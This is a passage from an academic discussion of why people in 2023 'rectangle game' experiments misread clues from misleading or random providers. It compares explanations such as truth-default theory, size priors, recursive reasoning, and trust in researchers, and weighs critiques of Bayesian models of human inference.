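Difficulty imagining what a provider might have done is only one possible cause of the helpful bias. People may also expect providers to help, or expect hidden rectangles to be small. They may guess cautiously because they can't tell what an opponent is trying to do, or assume that researchers would only set solvable puzzles. The table shows what each explanation predicts for people with a misleading provider in the 2023 rectangle experiments, and what those people drew.

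| Explanation | Cover story, no true rectangles shown | Cover story, four true rectangles shown | No story, no true rectangles shown | No story, four true rectangles shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They expect help | Large | Large | Small | Wider |
| They expect small rectangles | Small | Depends on the sizes shown | Small | Depends on the sizes shown |
| They can't work out the trick | Whatever seems simplest | Large | Small | Wider |
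| They sensibly retreat | All sizes | Large | Small | All sizes |
| They trust the researchers' puzzle | Small | Wider | Small | Wider |
| What people drew | Mostly small | Wider, but few large | Mostly small | Wider, but few large |

An explanation also has to account for people's errors with random clues. Even after feedback, people drew small rectangles too often when the provider chose clues at random, and Alister and colleagues found in 2026 that people who had previously been providers had the most trouble with such clues.

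### Expecting help

A strong prior that providers are helpful accounts well for the responses of people who were given no cover story. They had no reason to suspect anyone, and a misleading provider's marks look like a helpful provider's until the true rectangle appears.

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives a reason for a prior that information providers are helpful. He argues in his truth-default theory that believing others until something prompts doubt serves people well, because deception is much rarer in ordinary life than in the laboratory. Suppose a provider is honest with probability p, believing an honest provider brings a gain of g, and believing a deceptive one brings a loss of c. Trust is the better choice when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c. If 95% of messages are honest, you should trust them unless the loss from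 being deceived is more than 19 times the gain from believing an honest message.

Levine's favourite example comes from experiments in which research assistants pose as fellow participants. Real participants almost never suspect them, so they miss nearly all of these deceptions. When researchers ask people directly whether statements are lies, people answer correctly about 54% of the time. In the 2023 experiments, almost nobody without a story recognised the misleading provider, which looks like the same failure to suspect deception. The question that listed "misleading" as a possible answer came after the last drawing, too late to prompt doubt while they were playing.

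The game also lacked a cue that often exposes unhelpful people, which is an obviously off-topic reply. Ransom and colleagues imagine somebody who has shot a neighbour's hamster and responds to her question about it by talking about a new album. She learns nothing about the hamster, but the change of subject makes her suspicious. In the rectangle game, every mark is an answer to the question, so even a useless one can look like an attempt to help.

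The behavior of people who had read the story is much harder to explain with truth-default theory. The story gave them a reason for doubt, so the theory predicts that they would become suspicious, and most of them did describe the provider as unhelpful. Levine reports that warning people about possible deception reduces their tendency to believe others but doesn't remove it, which looks like the partial adjustment in the rectangle game. But someone warned that some statements may be lies should still believe many of them, whereas the cover story said that Ellie would earn more the worse the participant did.

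The theory is also about whether people believe what they hear, but Ellie could not lie. Participants could believe every mark and still conclude that the rectangle was large.

A defender of the strong prior could reply that people read the story but kept some doubt about it. Even a small doubt can matter. Suppose a learner reads that a computer picks the cells at random, but suspects, with a probability of 10%, that a perfect helper is marking two opposite corners. The learner then sees green marks at row 4, column 4 and row 6, column 5. There are 4,950 pairs of cells, and 480 of the 3,025 possible rectangles contain this pair, so a random provider produces these two green marks with a probability of about 0.00003. The helper produces them only if the six-cell rectangle with these corners is the true one, and then only half the time, because a rectangle has two pairs of opposite corners.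 That probability is about 0.00017, five times as high, so the marks strengthen the learner's suspicion.

The learner's probability that a helper chose the clues rises from 10% to 36%, and the probability of the six-cell rectangle rises from 0.2% to about 37%. The first probability rises because two random cells are somewhat unlikely to land inside the same rectangle, whereas a helper would choose both from inside it. A less precise helper would favour the smallest rectangle less strongly, but the calculation still shows how people who mostly believed that the clues were random could reasonably draw small rectangles.

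This defence does not fit the later blocks well. People saw four more random clues in each block, and many must have been marks no helper would choose, such as a red mark far from any green one. The doubt should have faded, so people should have drawn wider rectangles in the eighth block than in the second. Alister and colleagues found similar patterns in both, although the earlier block was noisier. The defence is also weaker for a misleading provider, because such a provider has a reason to put green marks inside the rectangle, and two green marks are then no longer a coincidence.

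### Expecting small rectangles

Alister and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated learner's flat prior may not match what participants expected. Participants who thought small or medium-sized rectangles were the most likely could have understood every provider perfectly and still avoided large ones.

A participant could reasonably start from either of two flat priors. If all 3,025 rectangles are equally probable, the average rectangle has 16 cells, because small ones fit on the board in many more positions. If each of the 100 combinations of height and width is equally probable, the average is about 30 cells. After the two green marks from a random provider, the averages are 39 and 54.

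Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can blame people's losses on bias only if the experiment gave participants the information a rational agent would need to find the best decision. Warner and colleagues met this standard for the prior by telling players that all the boats were equally likely. Alister and colleagues describe no similar instruction about how they generated the rectangles, so the size of a drawing on its own is weak evidence of error. Comparisons between groups are safer because the researchers assigned people at random, so the groups should have had the same expectations about size.

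A prior about size can also have the same effect as an assumption about the provider. For example, a learner might think that the clues are random but have a prior for each rectangle that is inversely proportional to the square of its size. After two green marks, this learner has exactly the same beliefs as one who has a flat prior and assumes strong sampling. Both give the six-cell rectangle a probability of 4%.

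More clues would distinguish a learner who expects small rectangles from one who assumes strong sampling. If two more green marks land in the same six cells, the first learner stays at 4%, while the second rises to 22%. Participants in the 2023 experiments drew a rectangle after every clue, so a reanalysis could check whether their preference for small rectangles was there from the start or grew as green marks accumulated.

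Alister and colleagues think their flat prior probably exaggerated the differences to expect between providers. Participants had so few clues that any expectation they shared would have made the groups' drawings more alike. That must be true if the expectation is strong enough, since somebody who is certain that rectangles never exceed twelve cells will draw a small one whoever the provider is.

A moderate expectation can have the opposite effect. For the earlier row of three cells, the table gives the probability of length 2 after "cell 2 inside" when the provider reasons for one round.

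| Prior for lengths 1, 2 and 3 | Helper | Random | Hinderer | Gap between helper and hinderer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the provider knows this | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, but the provider thinks they are equal | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

A learner who expects short blocks leans towards length 2 with every provider. But if the provider knows what the learner expects, the gap between a helper and a hinderer nearly doubles, because the provider chooses clues to suit those expectations. So an expectation of small rectangles better explains why everybody drew small rectangles than why the groups drew such similar ones.

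The feedback results also count against it as a full explanation. In the filler block that Alister and colleagues illustrate, all four kinds of provider give clues about the same hidden rectangle. If the other blocks worked the same way, all the groups in Experiment 2 saw the same true rectangles, and learning about sizes should have changed the rectangles they drew in the same direction. Instead, people with a helpful provider drew tighter rectangles than in Experiment 1 and the others drew wider ones, so they must have learned something about how the marks related to the rectangles.

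Asking people to guess before the first clue would show how much the prior matters. Researchers could use the distribution of these guesses as the model's prior and recalculate what an ideal learner would draw for each provider. If the new predictions match the drawings, people weren't biased toward assuming the provider was helpful and just expected smallish rectangles. If people given random clues still draw smaller rectangles than the revised model predicts, the bias is real. A stronger test would change people's expectations, for instance by showing half of the participants thirty example rectangles, most of them large. If the preference for small rectangles came from expectations about size, it should disappear in that group.

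### Knowing the aim but not the trick

Alister and colleagues suspect that people know Ellie is hostile but can't work out how she would place her marks, because that takes an extra layer of recursion. For people who had read the story, this fits the results better than a strong prior does, because it predicts that they will describe Ellie correctly and still draw the wrong rectangle. It also explains why seeing the true rectangles helped. But four examples of marks with their true rectangles should have shown many people how Ellie places her marks, and few of those who saw the examples drew large rectangles.

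Practice as a misleading provider did not help learners either, so the explanation failed the test that Alister and colleagues had set for it. The test may have been too strict, because people who choose misleading clues may not think about how the learner will respond. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, studied senders who wanted the same outcome as a decision-maker who was wary of them. Most senders communicated badly, and many did what would have worked only if the decision-maker had not been wary. Ballyk attributes the mistake mainly to a failure of contingent thinking (working out what would follow in each possible case), and less to incorrect beliefs or reluctance to lie. Senders did better when a prompt made them consider how decision-makers would respond.

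If practised deceivers in the rectangle game also chose marks without thinking through the learner's response, they had no insight to carry over. A prompt like Ballyk's might work where practice did not. Before drawing, participants could say which cells Ellie would have marked if the rectangle were large and which if it were small.

Random clues are a worse problem for this explanation. Interpreting marks that a computer placed at random doesn't require reasoning about another mind, since every rectangle that fits them is equally plausible. If recursion were the only difficulty, people should have found random clues the easiest, or at least no harder than helpful ones. But they also drew too many small rectangles when the clues were random.

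People's success with a helpful provider also doesn't show that they can reason recursively about a helper. A participant who always draws closely around the green marks will give the answer that fits a helpful provider without thinking about the provider at all. This participant will look like a skilled reasoner when the provider is helpful and a biased one otherwise.

### A sensible retreat

The α near zero that Alister and colleagues estimated for the unhelpful providers in Experiment 2 may reflect reasonable inferences by the participants. Someone who is unsure whether Ellie is misleading or uninformative, or how many steps ahead she is thinking, has some reasons to draw a small rectangle and others to draw a large one. If these reasons roughly balance, their best guess is close to the one they would make if the clues were random.

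A learner who is unsure only about which kind of opponent Ellie is would not be completely undecided, though. In the row of three cells, the misleading and uninformative providers both make length 3 slightly more probable after "cell 2 inside", so any mixture of the two does as well. A learner who assumes that the provider reasons for one round would be exactly undecided between lengths 2 and 3 only if they gave a helper a probability of 32% and a hinderer 68%. The big board is similar after the third clue, so a learner who is unsure which opponent Ellie is should still lean towards large rectangles. To end up at zero, with no lean either way, participants needed to keep some belief that the marks were helpful.

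The retreat also doesn't match the effect of feedback. Someone who draws rectangles of all sizes for lack of information should start with α near zero, then move towards negative values as the true rectangles reveal Ellie's method. Participants with a misleading provider started with positive values and moved to zero, so the retreat may describe their final responses but can't explain their initial ones.

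Schulz and colleagues found that, with enough feedback, people reverse the advice of a station that is usually wrong rather than just ignore it. But reversing advice about two policies only means choosing the other one, and people had 28 trials with that station, far more than the four rectangles.

Whether a retreat counts as a bias depends on the definition. Hahn and Harris (2014) distinguish several notions of bias in psychology and compare them with those used in statistics, machine learning and signal detection theory. Statisticians call an estimate biased if it misses the true value on average, and they sometimes prefer a biased estimate because its errors are smaller overall. Someone who draws a medium-sized rectangle for every opponent is biased in this sense, since the drawings will on average be too small for a misleading provider. But this policy avoids the largest errors and could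 be the best available to someone who can't identify the trick. That justification doesn't apply to the people in Experiment 1 who kept drawing small rectangles for a provider they described as hostile.

### Trusting the researchers

Ellie, the student in the story, was fictional, and the researchers' model generated most of her clues. Participants who guessed that she wasn't real could see both her and the researchers as information providers. They could believe that Ellie was hostile and still expect the researchers to have set a puzzle that was solvable from the marks.

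Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021), in *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, propose that people assume the options in front of them were chosen on purpose, even when an experiment's designers meant the options to be arbitrary. In their second experiment, 97 people chose a newspaper subscription. Online cost $99, print cost $125, and print and online together also cost $125. One group saw all three as ordinary offers. Another group read that the website had left the print-only offer up by mistake, although they could still buy it. A third group never saw the print-only offer.

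Among people who chose the online or the combined subscription, 18 of 30 in the first group took the combined one, compared with 8 of 31 in the second. The first group also rated access to print as more important. Both groups had seen the same prices, so the difference depended on whether somebody had meant to make the print-only offer. The samples were small, and the difference was only marginal in an earlier experiment with a cheaper online subscription, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

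Trust in the researchers would explain several findings. People would draw small rectangles for every provider in Experiment 1, including the random one, because the marks were their only clues to the puzzle. They would draw wider ones in Experiment 2, after seeing that the obvious solution was often wrong. And they could describe Ellie accurately when asked, because their drawings relied on the researchers rather than Ellie. Levine's example of the disguised research assistants shows how readily participants go along with what researchers present to them.

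But this explanation does not easily explain why people kept drawing too many small rectangles for random clues after seeing from four true rectangles that the marks did not outline the answer. The leaning towards 50% squares that Ota and colleagues found was just as persistent, over about 300 trials with feedback. They note that an expectation of cooperative communication could be a hyperprior, a general expectation that shapes more specific ones.

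No one has tested the idea in the rectangle game. Experimenters could have participants roll one ten-sided die for the row and another for the column, so that neither Ellie nor the researchers chose the marks. If people still draw tightly around marks they rolled themselves, trust in the researchers can't be the reason. The closest evidence is from Shafto and colleagues' 2014 experiment, in which students who picked their own marks did not draw tightly around them, though their marks also differed from those of the other groups.

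### Whether adjustable beliefs explain anything

Most of these explanations can be turned into a Bayesian model by giving the learner the right beliefs about providers, sizes or researchers, which critics of Bayesian psychology consider too easy. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected that many Bayesian modellers describe a problem and its ideal solution without explaining much about the mental processes involved or measuring the environment that is supposed to justify the learner's beliefs. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and the penalties for errors after seeing the data, and that simpler theories often predict the results just as well.

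The complaint about priors has a mathematical basis. For any single set of clues, a modeller can divide the observed proportion of guesses for each hypothesis by its likelihood, rescale the results to add up to 1, and get a prior that reproduces the guesses perfectly. Suppose 70% of people guess length 2 after a hinderer gives the clue "cell 2 inside", where a flat prior predicts 46%. A prior that makes length 2 about 2.7 times as probable as length 3 gives 70%. This fit is not evidence that people hold such a prior, because the calculation would work for any percentage.

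The prior can be tested by checking whether it also fits other groups. If providers choose their clues as before, it predicts that 73% of people will guess length 2 with a random provider and 79% with a helper. The modeller can't give each group a different prior, because random assignment makes the groups alike before they learn anything about their provider. A single expectation about size would have to fit all eight groups in each of the 2023 experiments, at each of the four clues.

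Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They distinguished the Bayesian approach, a way of building theories, from particular Bayesian models, which experiments can refute. They also denied that Bayesian modellers must believe that people reason optimally. Shafto and colleagues treat their own model in the same way.

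The rectangle experiments somewhat support the reply. Alister and colleagues tested a model with a flat prior and a learner who knew the provider's aim, and it clearly failed to predict what people drew when the provider was misleading. Nobody would have noticed this failure without a model of what an ideal learner would draw.

The critics have a stronger case about what happened next. Each explanation that treats the learner as rational assumes a belief that nobody measured, about the prior probability of help, the sizes of rectangles or the intentions of researchers. A simple alternative, which involves no probabilities, is that people draw closely around the green marks and then draw more loosely after finding out that this was wrong. This would produce most of the results of both experiments.

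This rule ignores where the red marks are, as long as the drawing leaves them out, so it can't explain why only the learners in the 2014 rectangle game who believed they had a teacher treated a red mark as a sign that the edge was near. Barnett and colleagues fitted rival models to the same answers in the Stick Contest and showed that a similar rule also missed the difference between the two groups of judges. Nobody has published such a comparison for misleading providers in the rectangle game, and it would show whether the Bayesian model explains the answers there well enough to justify its extra complexity.

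A model could describe mental processes, as Jones and Love demand, and still use Bayes' rule. People might consider only the few rectangles that come to mind first and weigh those correctly. If small rectangles around the marks come to mind first, people will draw them for every provider, even if they would say beforehand that large rectangles are common. Measuring their priors would then not explain their drawings, but giving them a list of rectangles would change their answers. Experimenters could show the marks with six possible rectangles, from smallest to largest, and ask which is most likely. If people who know that Ellie is misleading then choose the large ones, the bias lies in which rectangles they think of.
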